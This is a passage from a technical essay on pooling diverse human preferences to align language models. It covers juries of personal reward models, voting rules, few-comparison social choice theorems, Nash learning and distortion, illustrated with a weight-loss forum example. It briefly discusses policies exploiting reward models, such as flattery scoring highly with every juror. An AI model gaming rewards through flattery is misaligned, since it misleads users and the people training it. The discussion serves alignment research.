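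Freedman's main rule is instant runoff. She chose it because language models tend to write clusters of similar responses, and she wanted a rule with independence of clones. This is a good argument against plurality, the Borda count and Copeland, which lack that property, but it doesn't favor instant runoff over the Schulze rule. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze rule for the same reason, and that rule always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one.

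Freedman also suggests that a jury is harder to exploit than a single reward model, because a response must score well with many jurors and a flaw in one has little effect on the result. That would hold if the jurors were independent, but here they all use the same K functions. If the warmth function scores flattery too highly, so will every juror with a positive weight on warmth.

### Jurors from three centuries

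To test the pipeline, Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, as a stand-in for future changes in values. The experiment uses six moral dimensions from a psychological questionnaire instead of learning shared functions. The dimensions are care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the average weights by hand for two camps in each century, such as 16th-century traditionalists and reformists, and let individuals vary around those averages.

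The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote 78 responses to moral questions, and two separate runs rated every response from −2 to 2 on each dimension. Each simulated person made 20 comparisons, with choices drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. The regression estimated the person's weights from these choices. The fitted models then voted on ten responses to each of three questions, about women's rights, marriage and the punishment of witchcraft. Each jury had 30 members, either all from one century or ten from each of three centuries. Freedman drew each type of jury 200 times and compared four voting rules.

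The fitted models ordered pairs of responses the same way as the true weights 91% of the time for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so a typical ballot had about four to six pairs in the wrong order. These conditions were favorable, because the ratings of the responses were known exactly and every simulated person's values were a combination of the same six dimensions.

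Plurality, Borda, instant runoff and Copeland all had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases with a single-century jury, but in only one of three with a mixed jury. Freedman takes this as a sign that the voting rule may matter more when jurors are more diverse, but twelve cases are too few to show that. If jury type made no difference and the cases were independent, a gap at least this large in that direction would still appear about 24% of the time.

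The amount of disagreement within a jury can't fully explain whether the four rules agree. By Freedman's measure, two members of a 20th-century jury rank the responses with an average correlation of only 0.08 or 0.09, almost as low as in the mixed juries (0.01 to 0.06). Yet all four rules agreed on all three questions for the 20th-century juries. The only two cases where the rules disagreed for a single-century jury came from the 21st century, where the correlations were higher, at 0.49 and 0.40.

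### Two winners on women's rights

The first question was whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men. For mixed juries, plurality and instant runoff most often chose response 6, which says no on the grounds that heaven set man over woman. Borda and Copeland most often chose response 8, which says that women earned the vote through their work in the war and should receive it in orderly, lawful steps. The 21st-century juries preferred response 3, which demands the same rights without conditions.

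Freedman's average weights and the ratings of the responses are enough to calculate how much each camp values these three.

| Camp | Average number in a mixed jury | Response 3 | Response 6 | Response 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th-century traditionalists | 7.5 | −4.0 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| 16th-century reformists | 2.5 | −0.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 20th-century traditionalists | 5 | −1.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 20th-century liberals | 5 | 2.9 | −1.0 | 3.1 |
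| 21st-century progressives | 7 | 5.1 | −3.6 | 2.4 |
| 21st-century conservatives | 3 | −0.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Response 8 is a compromise that every camp likes fairly well, but few jurors rank it far ahead of the alternatives. If responses 3, 6 and 8 were the only options, then with individual variation included, about 13 jurors would put response 6 first, 9 would choose response 3 and 8 would choose response 8. Instant runoff would then remove response 8. Most of its liberal supporters would move to response 3 and its other supporters to response 6, which would win by about 18 to 12. In a direct contest, response 8 would have beaten response 6 by about 17 to 13, and Copeland and Borda scores both reflect this.

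A 20th-century jury is split between traditionalists and liberals, but response 8 comes close to first place in both camps. It therefore gets enough first choices to win under every rule. The result seems to depend on whether the compromise has first-choice support, which can vary from one question to the next within a divided group.

Because Freedman set the utilities, we can also see which winner serves the jury better. Going by the camps' averages, response 8 has the highest mean of all ten responses, 3.1 compared with 2.1 for response 6, and the highest minimum, since no camp values it below 2.4. Instant runoff, the pipeline's main rule, does not select response 8. It was chosen for its protection from clones, but that protection made no visible difference, as plurality had the same most frequent winner in all twelve cases.

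The Borda results also roughly indicate what a pooled reward model would have done, since such a model ranks responses by Borda count under idealised conditions. Freedman didn't train one for comparison. A mixed jury using instant runoff would probably have disagreed with the pooled model on women's rights and on marriage.

The winning response also depended on who was drawn for the jury, so a community that used a jury of 30 would often get a different answer if it drew 30 different people. Response 6 won the instant runoff in 67% of the mixed juries, and on the marriage question the most frequent winner won in only 41%.

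These results come from a simulation with three questions and no real members. Freedman acknowledges that the weights she set largely determine the winners that homogeneous juries choose. The experiment shows that the rule can change the response users see, but not how often this would happen in a real community.

### Members whose values the shared functions miss

Suppose Cleo, another member of the forum, has recovered from an eating disorder and objects to any draft that sets a calorie target. Neither of the two shared functions measures whether a draft does this. Drafts with calorie targets usually contain many numbers, so the regression gives Cleo a negative weight on numbers. Her ballot will then rank a draft that counts minutes of walking near the bottom, even though she wouldn't object to it. More comparisons would make the weight more precise but wouldn't correct the mistake, and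 her ballot would count as much as anyone else's.

Freedman's version allows negative weights. LoRe's weights must be zero or positive and add up to 1, so it can represent a dislike of numbers only if training happens to produce a function that rewards their absence. Representing the simulated 21st-century progressives requires negative weights on authority and purity.

Adding more functions would cover more people's preferences, but each one adds a weight to estimate for every member. With 40 answers per person, Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six functions. However, they measured the average improvement over all users, which would hardly change if a function mattered to only 2% of a community.

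The functions also depend on who supplied the original comparisons. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the gap between a personalised reward model's error on its training data and its error in the whole population. The bound shrinks toward zero as the number of raters grows, but if that number is fixed, it stays above zero however many comparisons each rater makes. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore prefer many raters with few comparisons each when learning the shared functions. Even so, a representative sample will contain few people like Cleo, and the functions will mostly reflect disagreements among everybody else.

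Average accuracy can hide this problem. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on fairness in personal reward models, measures how often other users agree with each simulated user's preferences and treats the 15% of users with the least agreement as the minority. Moderators could look for the problem by reporting accuracy separately for such a group. They could also hold back some of each member's comparisons as a test, but the results would be weak evidence about any one person, because a model that guesses at random gets at least four out of five comparisons right about 19% of the time.

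The gap matters most for Freedman's intended purpose. She proves a limit on how far a jury's values can drift from the population's if the operator keeps only jurors recruited in the last few periods. The limit is the sum of the error in the jurors' estimated weights, the chance error from sampling jurors, and an error from delay of at most (ω − 1)δ/2, where ω is the number of periods and δ is the most that values can change in one period. With five periods, the delay adds at most 2δ. But she measures values only in terms of the original functions, so the jury could stay within the limit and still be unable to express a dispute that those functions miss, such as a new one about weight-loss drugs.

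### When the language model chooses the rule

A group could skip the pipeline, give everyone's preferences to a chatbot and ask for a recommendation. Du tested this approach in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, an audit from August 2026 in which two users rated five options and asked a model to recommend one for both of them. Du focused on cases where the option with the highest total rating differed from the option with the highest minimum rating. The ratings in one such case were as follows.

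| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| User 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total score, but its score for User 1 is 1. Option D scores 4 for both users. When the users let the model choose the method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

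The audit collected 18,000 responses from these three models, half of them to random ratings and half to real film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. When the prompt didn't mention how to combine the ratings, the models recommended one option in 93% to 98% of the conflicting cases. When the users said they wanted to decide on the trade-off themselves, the models set out the alternatives and asked in all but one of 3,600 cases. When the users told the model to choose a method, it always gave a recommendation.

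The models' choices were too inconsistent to count as a rule. When not told which method to use, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest total in 96% of the cases with random ratings, but in only 56% of those with film ratings. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 44% and 27% of cases, respectively. Repeating the same prompt changed the recommendation in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

Du's cases involve only two users and numerical ratings, and the MovieLens users weren't choosing a film together. Larger groups that describe their wishes in words would presumably be harder for a model to handle. But in these cases, naming the rule in the prompt fixed the problem, and all three models chose the correct option in every one of 1,500 trials.

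## What one or two comparisons per person can reveal

Freedman's jury needs twenty comparisons from each member because it fits a separate ballot for each one. A rule that depends only on the group as a whole can work with far fewer comparisons per person if enough people take part. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) found that one comparison per member is enough to identify the response with the highest average utility, but not to measure how unequally a response treats people. Two comparisons per member are enough for both, and in principle for recovering the whole distribution of preferences.

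The paper proves theorems about an idealised population and contains no experiments. Earlier work on the same kind of model had shown that pooled training fails certain axioms, and a worst-case bound had ruled out any guarantee of coming within a constant factor of the best average utility. Those results assume a fixed set of voters and comparisons, whereas Ge and colleagues assume that whoever collects the data can choose the questions and keep sampling new members of the population.

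### Members as directions

The model is the weighted sum from low-rank reward modelling, θ·φ, where θ is a member's list of d weights and φ is a response's list of d features. Ge and colleagues also require the squares of each member's weights to add up to 1, so θ is a vector of length 1. Each member then corresponds to a direction, or equivalently a point on a circle if there are two features and on a sphere if there are three.

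A comparison between two responses depends only on q, the difference between their lists. The member picks the first response if θ·q is positive and the second if it is negative. q defines a plane through the centre of the sphere, and the member's choice shows which side of the plane they are on, but not how far from it.

### One comparison finds the average

Ana, from the weight-loss forum, cares about numbers and not about warmth, so her direction is (1, 0). Whatever pair of drafts she sees, the one she picks differs from the other in a direction within 90 degrees of her own. If the questions point evenly in all directions, her choices are spread evenly over the half-circle centred on (1, 0). When we average them, the sideways parts cancel and (0.64, 0) remains. The same is true of every other member, so for the whole group

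average chosen direction = 2c × θ̄

θ̄ is the average of the members' directions, and c is a known constant that depends only on the number of features. With two features, 2c is 2/π, or about 0.64. Dividing by 2c gives θ̄, and the average utility of any response is θ̄·φ. Each answer is a very noisy indication of one member's direction, but the noise averages out across members, so the moderators can estimate θ̄ without learning any particular member's direction.

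Suppose 55% of the forum resembles Ana and 45% resembles Ben, whose weights, scaled to length 1, are (0.44, 0.90). The average direction is about (0.75, 0.40). The three drafts from the personal reward model example have average utilities of 1.50 for A, 1.56 for B and 0.81 for C, so B wins narrowly.

Under these conditions, ordinary pooled training would find the same ranking. A pooled model with a linear reward fits best when its predicted choices have the same average direction as the members' real choices. If the questions point evenly in all directions, the model's average points along its own weights and the members' average points along θ̄, so the weights must also point along θ̄. In this theoretical model, uneven questions, rather than pooling, prevent a developer from finding the response with the highest average utility.

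The restriction to length 1 matters a great deal because it makes everyone's preferences equally strong. If the members who resemble Ana cared 20% more than the others, every member would still give the same answers as before, but A's average would rise to 1.72 and B's only to 1.67, so A would win.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) drops both this restriction and the linear model, and reaches the opposite conclusion. It proves that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with only two responses and two types of user. To see why, suppose members answer according to the Bradley-Terry formula. In one forum, half the members prefer A by 4 points of reward and half prefer B by 1. In another, three-quarters prefer A by 1.6 and a quarter prefer B by 10. A wins about 62.5% of comparisons in both forums,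 but the average reward favors A by 1.5 in the first and B by 1.3 in the second.

The two papers don't contradict each other, because Ge and colleagues get their positive result by assuming that everyone's preferences are equally strong and by asking about every direction in feature space. A community that doubts the first assumption should read "average utility" here as an average that gives each person's preferences the same strength.

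### Groups that look identical

One comparison per member gives no information about how widely utilities are spread. Three large groups illustrate this. In the first, members are spread evenly around the circle, so every mixture of tastes is equally common. In the second, half the members want numbers, half want to avoid them, and nobody cares about warmth. In the third, half want warmth, half want to avoid it, and nobody cares about numbers.

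In all three groups, every question splits the members 50/50. (If both camps are indifferent on a question, their answers would presumably split evenly too.) The average direction is zero, so every response has an average utility of zero. But the groups need different treatment. A draft full of numbers pleases half of the second group and annoys the other half, while it gives everyone in the third group the same utility. A warm draft divides the third group in this way and gives everyone in the second the same utility.

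The risk-adjusted welfare rule takes this into account by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of members' utilities from their mean. It picks the warm draft for the second group and the draft full of numbers for the third. Nobody could apply this rule with only one answer from each person, because the two groups would produce the same data.

The moderators can tell the groups apart by asking each member two yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the member would pick a draft with more numbers and more warmth than the alternative. The second is whether the member would pick a draft with more numbers but less warmth than the alternative.

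| Group | Yes to the first | Yes to the second | Yes to both | Spread of utility, draft full of numbers | Spread of utility, warm draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Split over numbers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Split over warmth | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

In the evenly spread group, each question gets a yes from a half-circle of people, and the two half-circles overlap in a quarter of the circle. In the group split over numbers, one camp says yes to both questions and the other says no to both.

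These two questions would miss some splits. If one camp wanted both numbers and warmth and the other wanted neither, everyone would be indifferent on the second question. About 25% would then say yes to both, as in the evenly spread group. Ge and colleagues therefore use random pairs of questions, which cover all directions.

### From two answers to the whole distribution

Ge and colleagues describe a group by its moments, which are averages of products of members' weights. The first moment is the average of each weight, or θ̄. The second, M₂, is a table with the average product of every two weights, and it gives the spread of utilities for any response:

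variance of utility = φᵀM₂φ − (θ̄·φ)²

The method for estimating the average direction also works for M₂. Each member answers two independent random questions, and the product of the two chosen directions is, on average, (2c)² times the product of the member's weights. The same argument with k questions per member gives the kth moment.

Two questions per member are enough to find all the moments, which together determine the distribution. One question is not enough, because two members with exactly opposite weights disagree on every question and so always add one yes and one no. Single answers therefore show only how many more members lie in each direction than in the opposite one. That determines the odd moments (the first, the third and so on) but not the even ones. To find the even moments, the proof splits any product of an even number of weights into two products, each of an odd number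 of weights. Two answers from the same person provide the needed information about both products.

One graded comparison can replace the two ordinary ones. Each member is asked whether they strongly prefer the first draft, meaning that its utility to them exceeds the second's by at least some threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the two drafts always differ by a total of 1. Members within 60 degrees of the question's direction then say yes. In the evenly spread group, 33% of members say yes whatever the question. In the group split over numbers, 50% say yes if the drafts differ only in numbers, and 0% if the drafts differ only in warmth. The answers identify the first two moments of the distribution for any threshold between 0 and 1, and the whole distribution for almost any.

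Using graded answers to learn more from each comparison requires "strongly" to mean the same gap in utility to everyone. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that asking people how strongly they prefer one answer is not straightforward in practice.

### Why datasets should keep annotator codes

Two answers help only if the dataset shows that the same person gave them. Without that link, only the two columns of 50% remain in the table above. Ge and colleagues note that alignment datasets typically don't keep annotator identifiers. Developers cannot make up for missing identifiers with a cleverer rule or more labels of the same kind. Anonymous single comparisons cannot, in general, support a rule that depends on how unequally members fare.

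Distributional preference learning, which predicts a spread of scores from pooled labels, also can't distinguish the three groups in the table. All three would produce the same training data, so it would have to predict the same spread for each.

This is easy to fix by giving each annotator a random code, without storing names. PRISM and Community Alignment already record which comparisons came from the same participant.

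### The same limit in other models

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) finds the same limit under quite different assumptions. It studies annotators who belong to a few hidden types. Binary comparisons don't identify the types, but rankings of three responses do. The paper's training method infers the types and trains a language model for each. Shirali and colleagues object that the method is complex and lacks guarantees.

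In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) treat people's utilities for a list of items as normally distributed and study whether choice data can reveal which items the same people tend to like. Suppose three responses, A, B and C, are equally popular on average. If tastes for them are unrelated, each is the favorite of a third of the members. If A and B are near-copies, C is the favorite of half the members, and A and B of a quarter each. Every pairwise vote is 50/50 in both cases, so these votes can't distinguish them. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that pairwise comparisons always leave infinitely many possible patterns of correlation, while asking people to pick the best of three identifies the pattern. A three-way choice contains two comparisons by the same person, because someone who picks C prefers it to both A and B.

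In tests on real ratings and rankings, the gain from three-way choices was modest. Each model saw how a person ranked four items and predicted which of two others that person preferred. On the sushi data in which everyone had ranked every item, a model trained on three-way choices was right 68% of the time, compared with 65% for the same model trained on pairs and 66% for a model without correlations. On jokes and films, the three-way model did about as well as the model without correlations. These datasets had strong average preferences, which left less for correlations to explain. On simulated data with no average preference and strong correlations, the three-way model reached 79%, while the model without correlations stayed at 50%. Three-way choices should therefore help most in a community that is deeply and evenly divided.

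If people answer partly at random, even asking them the same question twice is informative. Suppose that A and B each receive half the votes. If every member is undecided and picks at random, 25% will choose A twice. If half the members firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, 50% will choose A twice. Shirali and colleagues use this idea to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their correction needs only pairs of labels from the same person, which a second model uses to estimate how much members differ. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favored a compromise response, while the corrected version favored the responses with the highest average reward.

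Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it. Letting them answer "undecided" is another way to separate indifference from disagreement. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models people who hold several strong priorities at once, and finds that allowing this answer can considerably reduce the number of questions needed. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines the same ambiguity in anonymous labels, where disagreement can reflect lasting differences between people, indifference hidden by a forced choice, or both.

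Shirali and colleagues also tested a more demanding method. One person of each type labels every pair, and the reward model is trained only on pairs where they all agree. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than B depend on the sum of everyone's reward gaps, so the average reward can be learned from unanimous votes. With simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text, this model ranked 93.9% of test pairs the same way as the true average reward, compared with 89.6% for a model trained on everyone's pooled labels.

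The drawback is that the method discards many labels. If two types have reward gaps of 4 in opposite directions, they agree only about 3.5% of the time. In the experiment, the simulated users voted repeatedly on each pair until they agreed, which real members would be unlikely to accept. Shirali and colleagues suggest that fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the results may be more practical.

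### How many members are enough

Ge and colleagues also give upper bounds on the number of members needed to estimate each moment to within ε. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds grow as follows:

| Quantity | Answers from each member | Members needed |
|---|---|---|
| First moment (average direction) | 1 comparison | d/ε² |
| Second moment (spread) | 2 comparisons | d/ε² |
| Third moment | 3 comparisons | d²/ε² |
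| Third moment | 2 comparisons | (d + 1)¹¹/ε² |
| Any moment | 1 graded comparison | No bound yet |

The number of features matters because a random question reveals little about any one feature when there are many. At an error of 0.1, d/ε² is 600 for six features and about 410,000 for a raw embedding of 4,096 numbers. The moderators would therefore need a short list of features, and data from other communities to learn it from.

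The two rows for the third moment show the practical limits of the theorem that two comparisons identify everything. With six features, the part of the bound that depends on d is 36 for three comparisons and about 2 billion for two. These are upper bounds and better methods may exist, but for now the practical value of a second comparison is in estimating the second moment, whose bound grows at nearly the same rate as the first moment's.

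Even estimating the average utility takes many people when the responses are close. In the forum example, B's average utility is only 0.06 higher than A's. If forty members each answer one random question, the typical error in the estimate of that difference is about 0.39. Reducing it to 0.03 would take nearly 7,000 members. If members answer noisily, following the Bradley-Terry formula, and the drafts in each question differ by a length of 1, the moderators need about seven times as many people for the same accuracy.

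Rules that take inequality into account need even more data. According to the paper's bounds, halving the error takes four times as many members for average utility and sixteen times as many for risk-adjusted welfare. Nash welfare can be approximated from a few moments if utilities are positive and within a known range. If the highest possible utility is nine times the lowest, two moments give the average logarithm of utility to within 0.17, and four moments give it to within 0.025. Choosing a set of responses so that each member likes at least one is much harder. With six features, utilities of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, the theorem requires on the order of 120 moments.

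### Testing the assumptions

Linear utility can represent a member who wants as many numbers as possible in a response, or as few, but not one who likes two numbers and dislikes ten. Adding the square of the count as a feature would fix this, but it also adds a dimension. The weights must also stay the same for every prompt, so linear utility can't represent a member who wants exact figures about breakfast but wants them less after a relapse.

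The assumption that any comparison can be posed is probably harder to satisfy. With two features, a language model can write one draft with more numbers and less warmth than another. With thousands of features, many directions in feature space may not match any change a writer could make. If all available pairs differ only in numbers, we can't learn what members think about warmth, however much data we collect. Ge and colleagues leave the case where only some comparisons can be posed as an open problem.

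Comparing some options more often than others can change the result in practice. Shirali and colleagues estimated political groups' rewards from 1,519 Pew survey questions, then varied how often each answer option appeared in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking, which pooled training follows in theory, for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

The theorems also assume that people can be sampled at random from a large population. A forum with 100 active members can supply at most 100 people, and those who volunteer may differ from the rest, so it makes more sense there to ask each person more questions.

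The negative result is much more secure than the positive ones. If one comparison per member cannot reveal the spread of utilities when every question is available, it cannot do so when only some are. Dropping the linear model or the equal-length assumption only enlarges the set of populations that would give the same answers.

### Generalising to new people and new issues

An assistant will also face questions that nobody in the sample considered. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats a preference dataset as a random sample of pairs, each made up of one person and one issue. For issues with two possible answers, the developer picks the policy that agrees with the most sampled opinions, out of all the policies that the model could express. With probability 1 − δ, its agreement with the whole population, averaged over all issues, is within 2ε of the best possible if the number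 of sampled pairs is at least

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here c is an unspecified constant, and V is the VC dimension, which measures the model's flexibility as the largest number of issues for which it could produce every possible combination of answers. For a linear reward with d weights, V is d, so the requirement again grows roughly as d/ε². A model with forty weights could typically fit all forty of the forum's judgments whatever they were, so a perfect fit would be no evidence that it predicts answers to other questions.

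One answer per person is enough here because Qiu measures success by the share of people who agree with each decision. This measure doesn't account for strength of preference or protect the 45% in the forum. For issues with more than two options, Qiu proves a similar bound for rules that score rankings, such as Borda. If the issues are unrelated, the sample must grow in proportion to the number of issues.

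Sampling doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem either. Qiu shows that with three or more options and a model that can express any rankings, no method based on such samples can always meet all three of these conditions with near certainty as the sample grows: respect unanimous preferences, order two options without regard to the others, and settle on an order whenever the population isn't tied. A second theorem extends this to some models that can express only certain combinations of rankings.

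Qiu's bound counts independent pairs, and ten answers from one person are not independent. So to follow the majority across many issues, the forum's moderators should ask forty members one question each. For a rule that takes inequality into account, they should ask twenty members two questions each and record who gave which answers. Freedman used twenty comparisons per person for personal reward models, so forty questions would cover only two members. The moderators therefore need to choose the rule before they collect the judgments.

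## Nash learning and its groupwise version: one comparison per user

If the moderators ask each member for a single comparison, they learn what share of members prefer one response to another, but not how one person's answers relate to each other. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model from those shares alone. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model with a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer. They then looked for a policy (a rule for how often the language model gives each possible response) that no other policy beats.

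### Learning which response beats which

A preference model takes a prompt and two responses, y and z, and predicts P(y beats z), the share of people who would choose y, whereas a reward model scores one response at a time. To build a preference model, developers can start with a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then train it on human comparisons.

For two policies π and π′, P(π beats π′) is the chance that a random member prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. Nash learning looks for the policy with the best worst case:

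π* = the policy π that maximizes the minimum, over all rival policies π′, of P(π beats π′)

This describes a game in which two players each choose a policy and a random group member picks the winner of each round. Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee winning more than half the rounds. If both use a policy that guarantees half, neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

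In the weight-loss forum, A is the Condorcet winner, so always answering with A is the only policy that wins at least half its rounds against every rival. Nash learning therefore trains the assistant to give A every time, whereas the pooled model chooses B.

The choice of drafts affects Nash learning less than it affects a pooled reward model. The forum's pooled winner depended on how common C was among the drafts, but the share of users who prefer A to B is 55% however common C is. Munos and colleagues point out that an ideal preference model therefore doesn't depend on how developers sampled the pairs. A real model still predicts best for pairs like those in its training data.

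A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to solve the game exactly. Munos and colleagues approach the solution gradually with an algorithm called Nash-MD. In each round, it blends the current policy with the original model, then estimates how often each response beats a response drawn from the blend. The new policy is

new probability of y ∝ blend(y) × e^(η × P(y beats blend))

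where η is the learning rate. They prove that, with a penalty of strength τ for leaving the original model, the policy's distance from the equilibrium after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With many older methods, only the average of all past policies converges, so developers would have to store many copies of a large model. Nash-MD's latest policy converges by itself.

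The proof covers a policy stored as a table of probabilities, and the version for language models is an approximation. Munos and colleagues tested that version on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The judge preferred the best Nash-MD model to an RLHF model 60% of the time, and preferred a model trained only against itself, without the blend, 49% of the time. They caution that the test does not show either approach is superior, since the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

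### A cycle of three responses

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that Nash learning produces a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random. Nash learning therefore has the properties of maximal lotteries, including independence of clones.

The lottery becomes truly random when majorities form a cycle. Suppose three people rank three colors.

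| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Blue | Green |
| 2 | Green | Red | Blue |
| 3 | Blue | Green | Red |

Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. A policy that always answers "red" loses two-thirds of its rounds against a policy that always answers "green", and the other two single-color policies have the same weakness. A policy that answers with each color a third of the time wins half its rounds against any policy.

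If the margins differ, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the 23 ballots from Conitzer and colleagues, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7, so the maximal lottery picks B with probability 7/11. B gets the highest probability because it beats C, while A loses to C by a wide margin.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues used 2,048 simulated comparisons to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name its favorite color. When the simulated people's preferences formed a cycle, RLHF produced a model that always named the same color, and which color depended on chance. A model trained with a self-play method from the same family as Nash learning named each color about a third of the time.

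In another test, three of every five people ranked blue first, red second and green third, and the other two ranked red first, green second and blue third. The model trained with RLHF nearly always answered "red", as the Borda count predicts, but switched to "blue" when green was removed. The model trained with the self-play method answered "blue" in both cases. These tests trained a language model, but only on one prompt with three one-word answers.

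Munos and colleagues argue that a mixed policy suits a diverse population better. In their example, three types of people each care about only one pair of responses, and the three pairs form a cycle. Fully optimized RLHF always gives one response if one type is slightly smaller than the others, and always gives a different response if that type is slightly larger. In both cases, the Nash policy gives each response a probability close to one third.

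That stability depends on the cycle. In the forum, Nash learning switches from always giving A to always giving B if A's support falls from 51% to 49%. Even in a cycle, the probabilities depend on the margins between responses and may not match the sizes of the camps. A community that wants each camp to receive a proportional share of responses therefore needs a different rule.

### How often do cycles arise?

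Rewards cannot represent a cycle because they put all responses in one order. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that, without ties, some set of rewards agrees with every majority vote exactly when there is no cycle. They also proved that the Nash policy mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that it then mixes at least three.

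A cycle in the majority preferences isn't enough to make Nash learning produce a mixed policy. In one example, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, but a fourth response beats all of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so Nash learning always gives the fourth response. Because of the cycle, rewards can't match every majority preference, though they could rank the fourth response first.

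With three responses, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues proved that if at least three annotators rank the responses at random, the chance of having no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses n grows. The chance of a Condorcet winner also falls toward zero, roughly as 1/√n with three annotators and nearly as fast as 1/n with many. Both results hold even when some responses are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will usually fail to represent human preferences and that Nash learning will usually preserve some variety.

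This conclusion depends on treating rankings as largely random. Real drafts vary in quality, and people often agree about which are bad. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, September 2026) provides some evidence on real drafts. Its method, Best-of-Nash, works without training the language model. It draws 64 responses to a prompt, has a preference model judge all 2,016 pairs, solves the resulting game and picks a response from the equilibrium.

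In 73.8% of samples of 64 responses, the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner, so the Borda count and Nash selection returned the same response. By comparison, if many annotators ranked 64 responses at random, a Condorcet winner would exist only about 13% of the time.

The two rules also performed similarly overall when a language model compared the chosen responses with reference answers for 100 prompts from each of three datasets. A draw counted as half a win.

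| Dataset | Original model | Borda winner | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

With 100 prompts per dataset, differences of one to three points could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from choosing among 64 responses, regardless of the method used to choose. In a separate test on HelpSteer2, Hosseini and colleagues trained a reward model and a pairwise preference model on the same data. Best-of-Nash with the preference model won 68% of the time, while picking the response with the highest reward won 64%.

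Hosseini and colleagues say that the overlap reflects their data and doesn't show that solving the game is unnecessary. This seems right, because they used general-purpose preference models and prompts on which people share many standards. A forum whose members disagree about what help they want could easily have different Borda and Nash winners, as the weight-loss forum does with just three responses. But the result suggests that cycles are much rarer in ordinary use than the theorems about random rankings imply.

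### Distortion

Nash learning follows the majority in the forum, but that doesn't show whether A or B is better for the average member. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose by relying on comparisons. Each member's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and AvgUtil(π) is the average utility that members get from policy π. The distortion of a method is

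the largest value, over all possible populations, of AvgUtil(best policy) / AvgUtil(method's policy)

as the number of comparisons grows without limit. A distortion of 2 means that the method might deliver only half the average utility that was possible. When training limits how far a policy may move from the original model, the best policy must respect the same limit.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each member follows a separate Bradley-Terry model. A member with utilities u(y) and u(z) picks response y over response z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))). The number β, which is the same for everyone, measures how reliably members choose the response they value more. Members' utilities may differ in any way.

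Random errors help here because people make more of them when they barely prefer one response. Suppose the forum's larger camp values A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the smaller camp values A at 0 and B at 1. B's average utility is 0.945, compared with 0.55 for A, but if everyone always picks their favorite, A wins 55% of comparisons with B and Nash learning chooses A. If β is 4, the larger camp picks A only 60% of the time, while the smaller camp picks B 98% of the time. A then wins 34% of comparisons, and Nash learning chooses B.

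The general bound follows from a short argument. If a member's utilities for two responses are u and v, the first response's margin, its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, is 2σ(β(u − v)) − 1. Let s = (e^β − 1)/(e^β + 1), which is the margin when u = 1 and v = 0. As u − v rises from 0 to 1, the margin stays above a straight line of slope s and below one of slope β/2. It follows that

margin ≤ (β/2)u − sv

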